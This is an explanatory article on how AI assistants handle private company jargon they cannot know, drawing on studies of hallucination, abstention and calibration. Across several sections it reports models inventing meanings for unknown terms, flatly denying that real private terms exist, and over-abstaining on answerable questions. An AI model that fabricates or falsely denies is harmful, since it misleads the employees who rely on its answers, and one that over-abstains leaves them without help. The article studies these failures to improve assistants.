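# How AI assistants should handle private company jargon they cannot know

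## Private terms and the choices open to an assistant

A private term is a word, name or abbreviation to which an organization gives its own, unpublished meaning. Such terms are common in office work, and people use them in questions to AI assistants, the chat and search tools built on large language models. Suppose an employee of a software company asks, "Does the Larkspur account count as active for the Q3 RDR?"

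Three words in that request are private. Larkspur is the sales team's codename for one large customer. RDR is an acronym for the company's quarterly retention and downgrade report. "Active" is a redefined word, a private term that looks like an ordinary one. At this company, a customer is active if it is paying and someone there has logged in within the past 28 days. A customer that pays on time but last logged in five weeks ago is not active, though an outsider would reasonably assume it was.

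A stranger would spot some of these gaps more easily than others. Larkspur is also a flower and a town in California, but neither meaning is likely in a request about a software company's accounts. RDR is harder to spot because a public meaning could seem to fit. In British finance it stands for the Retail Distribution Review, a reform of how financial advisers charge their clients, and an assistant could easily assume that meaning in a request about accounts and quarters. Nothing signals that "active" has a private meaning, because its everyday meaning fits the sentence even though it is wrong here.

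Companies tend to redefine the words for things they count. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) gives examples from data teams, such as "revenue" that excludes cancelled orders and "region" based on the customer's location rather than the store's. Some companies write these definitions down, but at others only the analysts know them. There is also no standard public definition of an "active" customer to fall back on. According to *ChurnNet* (2026), retail researchers have counted customers as lost after 3, 6 or 12 months without a purchase, or after some multiple of the customer's usual gap between purchases.

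It is hard to say how often private terms confuse employees. *Introducing acronym answers in Microsoft Search* (wbaer, 2020), a Microsoft search blog post launching an acronym look-up feature, reports that 2–3% of employees' search queries relate to acronyms. The figure is almost seven years old, and the post doesn't explain how it was measured. It also leaves out everyone who didn't realize they were missing something, since hardly anybody searches for the meaning of a word like "active". The same post mentions that one acronym can have several definitions inside a single company. Microsoft's help page *Find acronym definitions* adds that company acronyms puzzle newcomers and people new to a department as well as outsiders. An assistant that asks its user for a definition may therefore be asking someone who doesn't know it.

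### Why training does not supply the meaning

A language model learns from the text its developer could obtain, most of it public. The RDR's definition of "active" is on an internal wiki page or in somebody's memory, so it was not in the training data. A capable model could perhaps infer roughly what the definition covers, since a software company probably cares about payment and logins. But it could not infer the 28 days, because the company could as easily have chosen 30 or 90.

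In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) model such facts mathematically as "arbitrary facts", where the right answer to each question is random and independent of the others. Birthdays are the standard example, since knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next person's. The paper considers a model that has just finished pretraining, its first long round of learning from text, and whose probabilities are well matched to that text. It proves that the model's error rate on arbitrary facts is, roughly, at least the share of them that appeared exactly once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays.

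A company's private definition of a term never appears in a model's training text. A larger model can store more of the rare facts in that text and reason better from them, but neither ability lets it recover the missing definition.

An assistant that lacks the definition of a private term can still avoid a wrong answer by saying it does not know. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer only a fixed list of questions, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate (state plausible falsehoods).

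Experiments on company data suggest the same. Rumiantsau and Fokeev put 100 questions about a retail database to three frontier models of early 2026. Given only the database's layout, the models answered between 45.5% and 50.5% correctly, a spread too small to rank them. Adding a four-kilobyte document of business definitions raised all three to about 68%, again with no distinguishable difference between them. Both researchers work for Cube, which sells software for managing such definitions, so the results warrant some caution.

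Even skilled people need the definitions. In *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested human experts and AI systems on writing database queries that follow a company's internal rules. On a sample of 212 questions, the experts got 33.5% right without the rules, 46.2% with long background documents, and 84.0% with the few relevant rules picked out for them. The best AI system improved only from 6.1% to 20.3% on the same questions, so missing rules explain only part of its errors. The queries are also long and hard to write.

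Tests built on public data tend to hide these difficulties. *Mind the Data Gap* (Kayali, Wenz and colleagues, January 2025) introduced Goby, a benchmark made from the working data of an events-marketing business. It has nearly 1,200 tables, and a model must identify what kind of thing each column holds, using labels devised by the business's experts. With the permitted labels listed in the prompt, the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, was 0.71 on Goby and 0.89 on VizNet, a benchmark of public tables.

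The models tested were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both long obsolete. The score also rose to 0.85 when the prompt laid out the labels as a full hierarchy, although the marking then accepted some neighbouring labels too. The size of the gap is therefore no guide to current models, but its direction is still a reason to doubt that a public benchmark predicts how well an assistant will do on company data.

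### Five responses

An assistant that receives the Larkspur request can do one of five things.

| Response | What it looks like here |
|---|---|
| Answer | "Yes, Larkspur is active." |
| Guess and flag it | "Probably yes, if 'active' means a paying customer. I haven't seen the RDR's own definition." |
| Search | Look for Larkspur, RDR and "active" in the company's documents, then answer from what turns up |
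| Ask | "What makes an account active in the RDR, and when did Larkspur last log in?" |
| Abstain | "I can't tell. I don't have the RDR's definition of an active account." |

Searching usually means retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a document store and gives the model passages that seem relevant, and the model answers from them. RAG is a common way to connect a model to private company data, though *From Search to Reasoning* (2025) warns that accuracy and relevance remain problems.

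A search can also find nothing because nobody wrote the definition down. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) describes a system for this situation in business reporting. The model receives the company's approved definitions, and if a request uses a measure that has none, the model should ask, decline, or offer an approved alternative. Automatic checks enforced the rules on who may see which data, with no violations. But the model had to judge for itself whether a measure lacked a definition, and even the strongest of the four models Pillai tried sometimes failed to recognize this.

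An assistant abstains when it withholds an answer and says that it lacks the needed knowledge or evidence. Over-abstention is the error of abstaining on a question the assistant could have answered correctly. Abstaining on every question would avoid misleading users but leave them without help.

Researchers often hold that a model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and abstain when it lacks the fact needed to answer. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) gave six models a set of trivia questions, over half of them ambiguous, and found that by default the models rarely did either. They also found that clarifying a question does little for a model that lacks the fact. When they replaced ambiguous questions with unambiguous versions, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had more of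 the facts, rose from 59.1% to 68.7%.

That division works poorly for private terms. One prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) tells a model to abstain if it cannot reliably answer under any plausible reading of the question. Under that instruction, the model should abstain on the Larkspur request, because it has no reliable answer under any reading. Yet the user may well know the definition, and one question would get it. Asking about a private term can therefore supply the missing fact, while a clarifying question about trivia only establishes what the user meant.

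### When an answer is worth the risk

The choice among the five depends on what a mistake costs and how likely one is. Score a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the chance of being right is p, an answer is worth on average

p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c

and this exceeds zero, the value of abstaining, only when p > c/(1 + c).

The idea is old in statistics. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, credit C. K. Chow with formalizing the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. Kalai and colleagues reverse the rule by first picking a confidence threshold t, then setting the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. Most popular AI benchmarks have no penalty for wrong answers, so the threshold is zero and any guess is better than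 not answering.

Suppose a wrong entry in the RDR is a serious nuisance, so the penalty for a wrong answer is c = 4. The threshold for answering rather than abstaining is then 4/5, or 0.8. If the assistant has a 70% chance of being right about Larkspur, answering has an expected value of 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. If it first asks the user for the definition, its chance of being right rises to 97%. After subtracting 0.1 for the user's time, the expected value of asking is 0.97 − 4 × 0.03 − 0.1 = 0.75.

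Asking can still be better than abstaining when the user may not know the definition. Suppose the user is new and has only an even chance of knowing it, and the assistant abstains if the user doesn't. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.325, where 0.85 is the value of an answer that is right 97% of the time. It is better than abstaining as long as the chance that the user knows is above about one in eight. In the original case, where the user has the definition, the assistant should skip the question only if its p is above 0.95.

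The same calculation applies to flagged guesses and searches. Flagging a guess lowers c, the penalty for a wrong answer, because a warned reader can check the guess before pasting it into a report. If c falls from 4 to 1, a guess with a 70% chance of being right is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is better than staying silent but worse than asking. A search is like a question that uses computing time instead of a colleague's attention, so there is reason to search first, as long as the results are good enough to answer from.

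All these penalties are invented, and a company would have to set its own. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) sets them for robots that must execute, question or refuse an instruction. If the penalty is 5 for carrying out an ambiguous instruction and 1 for asking a needless question, the robot should act only when it is more than 5/6 sure that the instruction is clear. If the danger is an unsafe instruction, with a penalty of 20, the threshold rises to 18/19. An assistant could likewise have one threshold for a casual question and a much higher one for a figure that goes to the board.

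The rule works only if the model can estimate p, which requires calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Suppose the assistant puts its chance of being right about Larkspur at 96% when the true figure is 70%. It will answer and lose 0.5 on average, when asking would have gained 0.75. Asking an unnecessary question lowers the score by 0.1.

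Terven and colleagues note that their version of the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its true chance of success. They trained a separate component to decide which of a model's trivia answers to release. On new questions from the same collection, it released more answers than a simpler confidence filter did, and fewer of them were wrong. On a second collection, it scored worse than it would have by abstaining every time. Company jargon probably differs more from either collection than the two differ from each other. Redefined words may be the worst case, because Wu and Xiao (2026) found in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* that a model's stated confidence and its consistency over repeated answers were about as good as chance at separating wrong answers from right ones.

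## What models do with names they have never seen

An assistant must recognize that it doesn't know what a private term means before it can ask about it or look it up. Codenames should be among the easier cases, but companies rarely publish them, so researchers usually test models on made-up names instead.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, invented 62,411 terms and names and tested 23 language models on them, six on the full set and the rest on samples.

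To invent a technical term, they first cut real words into pieces and joined pieces from different words, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule". They then replaced half the words of a real term with other words, real or blended, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". For names of events, conferences and the like, they attached a common pattern such as "Methods in" to a rarer phrase such as "Intelligent Human".

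Some recombined names happen to be real, so Jung and Gonen searched for every candidate in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded any that appeared even once. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates, about 28%. They also removed some of the names that shared a pattern. They then had a model search the web for 2,260 of the remaining names. It flagged 4.6% as real, and excluding those barely changed the results.

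The models then answered questions about whether each thing exists, what it means, and what its date or place is. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained, and every reply that did not abstain counted as a hallucination. On 120 sampled replies, the judge agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

### Asking what a term means

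The six models tested on the full set hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether something exists and on 33.4% of questions about what it means. A model will often say that a term does not exist when asked whether it does, yet treat it as real when asked for its meaning. Jung and Gonen suggest that the wording causes this, since "What does X mean?" presupposes that X exists. Unfortunately, employees mostly ask what a term means.

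Hallucination rates varied widely between models. Across all four kinds of question, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3%. Excluding Gemma lowers the two averages to about 10% and 23%, but asking for the meaning still more than doubles the rate.

All six are fairly small open models. The table adds some larger and newer ones, with hallucination rates on a sample of 1,060 invented medical, scientific and legal terms.

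| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Google model in the study, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash on both questions. Larger models were not reliably better either. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate on meaning questions fell from 22.8% for the smallest model to 8.0% for the 14-billion-parameter one, then rose to 13.7% at 32 billion. The large Llama model hallucinated almost twice as often as the small one.

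The reasoning models, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, did well on existence questions and badly on meaning questions. The comparison with other models is loose because the study didn't include a non-reasoning version of either, but AbstentionBench, a broader test of unanswerable questions, also found that reasoning training makes models abstain less. Letting GPT-OSS reason more seemed to help, and its rate on meaning questions was 41.0% at the medium setting. But at that setting the model finished only about 80% of its answers before reaching the length limit, and Jung and Gonen scored only those, so the unfinished fifth could easily have changed the result.

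Training on a specialist field had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, hallucinated on 47.2% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90.1% for the general model. For Mistral, specialist training raised the hallucination rate from 66.8% to 76.0% on medical terms in the medical version, and from 63.8% to 89.7% on legal terms in the legal version.

Keng and Sun's *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem with real jargon. It compared a general Llama model with a version trained further on medical text. The medical version chose the right definition of a medical term 74.1% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the general one, a gap small enough to be noise. The medical version was clearly worse at judging whether a word in a patient's notes was jargon (53.1% compared with 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%), mostly because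 it mistook ordinary words for jargon. It was also more overconfident on both tasks.

### Invented names as a stand-in for rare ones

Jung and Gonen have some evidence that results for invented concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry", carry over to real names such as company codenames. They compared eight models' abstention rates on invented concepts with their rates on rare real concepts, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which appear at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, the rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with those for rare concepts and 0.306 with those for common ones.

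Correlated rates rise and fall together but need not be equal. Still, when the models abstained, their replies to invented and rare concepts were also similar in kind, and differed from their replies to common ones. We should expect this if a model's behaviour depends on how often a name appeared in training rather than on whether the thing exists. Models would then treat a codename that has never left the company much like an invented name.

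A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it tends not to answer questions in general. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B were the best of the six core models at abstaining on invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more on common ones, so some of their apparent skill may be over-abstention.

Even a reply that abstains can mislead. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies by hand, checked their specific claims against the web, and found something false in 11 of them (17.2%). When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B gave a reply that correctly disclaimed any knowledge of the event but then described a made-up derailment near Atlanta's airport.

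Some models also swapped the invented term for a similar real one without saying so. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", a model might explain the "death-inducing signaling complex", a real term in cell biology. Jung and Gonen could not measure how often this happens, but it is a serious risk with company acronyms. An assistant makes the same swap if it explains the Retail Distribution Review to someone asking about their company's RDR, even though everything it says about the Review may be true.

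### Features that mark a name as known

Research on the internal workings of language models offers a partial explanation for these errors. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many "features" that each tend to become active for one recognizable kind of input. They classed the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs as known if the model got at least two facts about them right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

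Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, regardless of what kind of thing was named. For example, one feature responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and another to the invented title *20 Angry Men*.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect the answer by changing the features' strength while the model was running. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "known" feature made refusals slightly rarer. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, until they strengthened the "known" feature, and then it made up an answer. The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models.

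They also found part of the mechanism behind this. When the model answers a question about a known name, later parts of the model attend to the name and retrieve facts associated with it. The "unknown" feature reduces this attention, so the model retrieves less.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, because a circuit that is normally on makes it say that it has too little information. Features for known entities switch this circuit off, so Claude answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines those about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude said that Batkin plays chess.

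The same mistake can happen without interference. According to Anthropic, Claude may recognize a name but know nothing else about the person. The "known entity" features can then switch off the refusal anyway, and Claude makes up a plausible answer.

A private term could easily cause this error. Larkspur and RDR both have public meanings. If either activates the "known" features, the model may answer even though its training data included nothing about the customer or the report. A made-up word such as "entermolecule" should be safer. This is a hypothesis, since neither group tested company vocabulary, but two results fit it. Jung and Gonen found that models hallucinated more about invented concepts that looked more plausible, although the correlations were only about 0.2. Wu and Xiao found more errors on redefined words than on invented ones.

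*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) adds that recognizing a name is separate from answering reliably. In a study using Polish-language questions, an internal signal distinguished known from invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians at every model size tested. But the signal measures only familiarity, so it could be high for a project named after a flower even when the model knows nothing about the project.

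It is less clear that other models decline by default. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models and found almost the reverse order. Parts of the network that promote answering act early, and parts that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to outweigh the early push towards an answer.

Just before the model produced its first word, they took the score of the most likely word to begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely word to begin an abstention. This difference was higher for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one about 81% of the time on average, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models' internal activity therefore contained evidence that a question was unanswerable, and they often answered anyway.

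The two accounts may describe different situations. Anthropic looked at questions about named people, whereas Nguyen and colleagues tested different models on open questions with no definite answer and reading exercises with missing evidence. Neither account shows what happens when an assistant encounters a codename, but both suggest that some errors occur because a model fails to act on a warning, not because it lacks one.

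If so, the warning should be usable. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the parts of the network involved in the decision. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model itself, with fewer needless abstentions. The method needs access to the model's internal activity, which a company normally does not have when it rents a model from a developer.

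### "It does not exist" and "I do not know it"

PhantomBench was designed for things that do not exist, so denying that a term exists is a good answer there, but it is false for a private term. The judge's definition of abstaining also covers asking for more context or answering a revised question. All the replies below could therefore count as abstentions, but some are much more useful than others to an employee who asks about the RDR.

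| Reply | When the term is private |
|---|---|
| "There is no report called the RDR." | False |
| "I don't know what RDR means at your company." | True, and it tells the user what is missing |
| "Did you mean the Retail Distribution Review?" | The wrong meaning, but the user can correct it |
| "Which team uses this term?" | A clarifying question, which may lead to the definition |
| "Going by the letters, it may be a retention report." | A flagged guess, and a fairly good one here |

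Under the scoring rule from the previous section, the first reply is a wrong answer and receives the full penalty c. It could especially harm a new employee, who may conclude that they misheard the name. A company choosing a model would therefore need to know how many of its abstentions were flat denials, in addition to its PhantomBench score.

A model has little basis for denying that an unfamiliar name refers to something real, because it fails to recognize many real people and things. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people, projects and other named things. They scored each by the share of models that could state a specific, correct fact about it that wasn't in the question.

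Engineers and researchers credited on the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's published report on that model, averaged 0.09, meaning that about nine models in ten did not show that they knew a given person. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12. Invented people scored 0.02 or less, only slightly below the real engineers and researchers. If models so often fail to recognize people with a public record, their failure to recognize an internal codename is almost no evidence that it is invented.

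Li and Shi also told the models to reply "unknown" if they did not recognize a name. That wording is also sensible for private terms, because it indicates a gap in the model's knowledge without making a claim about the world.

Web search does not solve this problem. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial assistants with web search often abstain correctly on invented terms, probably because the search finds nothing. But a public search for a real private term should also find nothing, or nothing relevant. An empty result shows only that the term is not public, and an assistant that takes it as proof that the term does not exist will deny real codenames more confidently than it would without search. A search for RDR could be worse, since it would return pages about British financial advice. Jung and Gonen add that privacy can rule out web searches in some settings, and a company may well not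 want its codenames sent to a search engine.

Searching the company's own documents and finding nothing is better evidence, but not conclusive, because some definitions were never written down. "I found no definition of Larkspur in the documents I can search" would be accurate whether or not a definition exists.

### A test on real company acronyms

*Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 600 acronyms from the internal pages of Atlassian, the software company where the researchers work. The models had to explain each acronym from memory, without company documents. The researchers call this task Acronyms Memorization (AM).

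None of the six models did well. Llama 3.3 70B had the best average correctness score, 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.16 and the smallest model 0.10. The paper also reports that scores were below 0.3, a figure that covers both the acronyms and a second task on internal facts, where the best score was 0.18.

These models are old, and newer ones might guess somewhat better. The scores above zero probably reflect acronyms that are also used elsewhere, lucky guesses and partial credit. The grading is also imperfect. GPT-4o wrote the reference definitions using retrieved documents and then graded the answers, and human experts reviewed only a subset of the references that had received low confidence scores.

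More importantly for users, the score measures only how closely a reply matches the reference definition. A model that admits it does not know an acronym and one that invents an expansion could both score close to zero. Low scores therefore show that models lack the definitions, but not that they make them up.

Wang and colleagues recommend further training on company data. This could teach a model the acronyms in that data, but the specialist versions of Mistral are a reason for caution. A model trained on Atlassian's pages might explain last year's acronyms correctly but also become more likely to invent a meaning for one coined last week. A company that tries this should test the trained model on made-up acronyms as well as real ones.

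## Ordinary words with private meanings

Unlike a codename, a redefined word such as "active" gives no sign that a definition is missing. Wu and Xiao tested how language models handle such words. Their opening example comes from a real distribution contract.

In this contract, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an attachment called Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report any unauthorized use of the Trademarks to the manufacturer. Suppose the distributor finds another company using a confusingly similar name that is not in Exhibit A. Someone who had read only the reporting clause would probably report it, but under the definition the distributor does not have to. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, got this question wrong without the definition and right with it.

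Companies do the same with the word "active". Fortune reported that the furniture retailer Wayfair counts customers as active if they have bought something in the past year. The RDR's definition allows only 28 days without a login.

### Why writers leave definitions out

Wu and Xiao explain the missing definitions with an idea from psychology. Clark and Murphy (1982) argued in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* that people design each remark for particular listeners and rely on common ground, the knowledge and beliefs they share with those listeners. Common ground can come from belonging to the same community, experiencing something together, or having talked before. Two people who work on the RDR both know what "active" means there, so it would be strange for one to define it for the other.

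Clark and Murphy describe an experiment in which people had to interpret unusual expressions. Most understood that a man who "does a Napoleon" for the camera tucks a hand inside his coat. People could interpret "Do a Nancy King to the salad" only after hearing a suitable story about Nancy King, because the researchers had made her up. A private term works similarly, since an outsider can know every word in a sentence and still lack the one fact needed to understand it.

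According to Wu and Xiao, the common ground between a language model and the writer of a contract is mostly how words are generally used. The writer expects readers to have seen the definitions, but the model often gets only a passage or two.

A new employee in this position might ask a colleague, but language models are less likely to ask. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models tried to establish common ground far less often than people did, and tended to carry on as if they already had it. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), a study of real chat logs, reports that later failures of this kind are more likely when one happens early in a conversation.

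### How the experiment worked

Wu and Xiao used four sets of multiple-choice questions, each with four options.

| Question set | Source of the private meanings | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Vocabulary made up for a trading desk and a restaurant group | 761 |
| Contracts | Commercial contracts | 1,500, plus a separate set of 671 |
| Reddit | Glossaries of 35 online communities | 1,391 |
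| Exchange | Documentation of a decentralized cryptocurrency exchange | 379 |

The contracts come from *CUAD*, a collection that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) built with dozens of legal experts. The experts marked the clauses that matter in a contract review, but they did not write Wu and Xiao's questions.

Each question was about one use of a term in a passage. A model answered it once without the definition and once with some form of definition in the prompt. For the synthetic set, Wu and Xiao decided in advance whether each term would be a redefined common word, an invented word, or a common word with its usual meaning, so this set is the best for comparing the three types.

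The synthetic set also has the most reliable answers. Language models wrote the answer keys for all four sets, and Wu and Xiao had two models check 20 questions from each against the sources. Both models supported the stored answer on 18 of the synthetic questions, 13 of the contract questions, 5 of the exchange questions and 3 of the Reddit questions. One author then reviewed 27 questions, most of which the models had disputed, and judged 14 to be invalid or unsupported by the source, including one whose only options were the letters A to D.

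Removing those 14 barely changed the results that Wu and Xiao rechecked, but nobody has reviewed most of the other keys. Even the Trademarks question is arguable, since a lawyer might say that using a confusingly similar name misuses the listed one. Wu and Xiao treat the Reddit and exchange results as exploratory.

Before testing the models without definitions, the researchers checked that they could apply definitions they were given. The check used 1,244 questions from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), each of which gives a word or symbol a new meaning that the model must use. In 2023, larger models often did worse on this task. Every model family did better than chance at its smallest size, but over half did no better than chance at their largest.

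The newer GPT models usually follow a new meaning for an ordinary word when the prompt defines it. GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 95.0% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra on 99.8%. When the prompt left out the definition, both used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new meaning on only 63.0% of the questions, so defining a word in the prompt does not work reliably with every model.

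### Familiar words cause the most errors

The table gives the error rates on 456 synthetic questions that two models answered without definitions.

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Redefined common word | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The last row shows roughly how hard the questions are without private meanings. In that row, GPT-6 Astra made about 72% fewer errors than DeepSeek. It made about half as many on invented words but only 17% fewer on redefined words, as we would expect if a stronger model still cannot work out a missing definition.

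The redefined words were riskier than the invented ones, even though models had seen the redefined words many times in training and had never seen the invented ones. A model has to work out the meaning of an invented word from the passage, but it already has a meaning for a redefined word, and that meaning fits the sentence and supports one of the wrong options. Clark and Murphy noticed a similar asymmetry in people. Listeners can be sure that an expression like "to Houdini" is new and needs working out, but they "cannot be certain for the rest".

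The two types of word therefore need different precautions. PhantomBench showed that models often invent meanings for made-up terms, but a company can at least search its documents for strange-looking names and list them. That search would miss an ordinary word like "active". When Wu and Xiao tried to predict errors from how common a term was, the AUROC never exceeded 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

### Asking again gives the same wrong answer

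If a model's confidence dropped when it lacked a definition, an assistant could look up definitions only in those cases. Wu and Xiao tested for this drop in DeepSeek V4 Flash. They took its first answer to each of the 761 synthetic questions, then asked each question ten more times with some randomness in the output. They also asked the model how confident it was.

The first answer was wrong on 229 questions. On 93 of them (41%), all ten later answers repeated the same mistake. Wu and Xiao call these stable errors. A majority vote of the ten answers was still wrong on 142 of the 229.

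| Kind of word | First answers wrong | Stable errors | Still wrong after a vote | AUROC, disagreement among answers | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined | 168 of 461 | 44% | 65% | 0.557 | 0.463 |
| Invented | 40 of 158 | 30% | 58% | 0.641 | 0.715 |
| Usual meaning | 21 of 142 | 33% | 43% | 0.603 | 0.644 |

The AUROC figures come from the smaller set of 456 questions. For redefined words, the margins of error for both signals include 0.5, so neither was reliably better than chance. Stated confidence gave some warning on invented words, which fits the idea that a model is more likely to detect a gap in its knowledge when the word itself is unfamiliar.

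The result for disagreement may be slightly too pessimistic. On 61 of the 229 questions, the first answer was wrong but all ten later ones were right. These questions count as safe under the disagreement score because the ten later answers agree with one another. Comparing those answers with the first would have exposed these 61 errors, but not the 93 stable errors.

Stable errors also occur on questions about public facts. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) asked models trivia and science questions and separated out the wrong answers that stayed the same over 15 further samples. A method that detects errors by measuring disagreement among answers had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. Some of this drop follows from the definition, since a model that always gives the same answer shows no disagreement. More worryingly,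 larger models made fewer of the other errors but about as many stable ones.

Letting the model reason at length may not help here either. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two models' answers with reasoning on and off, using five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. Reasoning reduced errors overall, but in all ten comparisons it made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. Althoubi also tried seven methods of giving more weight to confident answers when counting votes, but none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

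### Asking a second model

Another possible check is to ask a different model. Tan and colleagues found this promising because the models they studied rarely made the same stable errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a stable error.

Wu and Xiao found much more overlap. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave wrong answers to 78% of the synthetic questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. They counted any error on the same question, which is a looser test than requiring the same repeated answer. But there is also reason to expect more overlap with redefined words than with trivia. One model may have learned a piece of trivia that another missed, whereas both know the everyday meaning of "active" and neither has the company's definition.

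In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on the same legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more errors in common. If a company upgrades both its assistant and the model that checks it, the two may therefore agree more often, including when both are wrong.

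### Why "abstain when unsure" fails here

A rule that tells an assistant to abstain when unsure works only if the assistant is less sure when it is wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 69 of the 156 redefined-word questions in the smaller set wrong, an error rate of 44%. If its confidence predicted errors no better than chance, abstaining on the third of questions where it was least confident would remove about 23 wrong answers and 29 right ones. About 46 of the remaining 104 answers would be wrong, so the error rate would still be 44%.

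Raising the confidence threshold for answering would not help much with redefined words, because right and wrong answers have similar confidence scores. It would help more with ordinary overconfidence. For example, if answers with 95% confidence were right 70% of the time, and answers with 80% confidence were right 40% of the time, a company could raise the threshold to screen out more of the wrong ones.

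A better rule would depend on what the assistant has read rather than on how confident it feels. It would answer the Larkspur question only if it had the RDR's definition of "active". It is hard to decide which words need a definition first, because looking up every common word would be slow and asking about every one would frustrate users.

Models may be able to spot ambiguous terms if someone tells them to look. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), models had to find the ambiguities in business tasks. They were very good at spotting imprecise definitions, with F1 scores above 0.93. However, the prompt explained the types of ambiguity with examples, and each task contained exactly three ambiguities. An assistant at work would not know whether a request contained any.

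Wu and Xiao required every model to choose one of the four options, and did not let it ask a question, abstain or search for the definition, so the error rates are for forced guesses. An assistant that could do those things might avoid some of these errors, but the weak warning signals are a reason to doubt that it would do so at the right times.

### The definition has to come from the source

Supplying the definition worked very well on the synthetic questions. Wu and Xiao compared three versions of the definition: the original wording, a short explanation that a model drafted from the source, and an explanation of the term that DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote without seeing the source.

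| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | | |
| Original wording | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| Drafted from the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| Model's own explanation | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

The model's own explanation changed many answers but improved only seven more than it made worse. Telling an assistant to "define the key terms first" is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, because the assistant will probably write down the everyday meaning and then rely on it.

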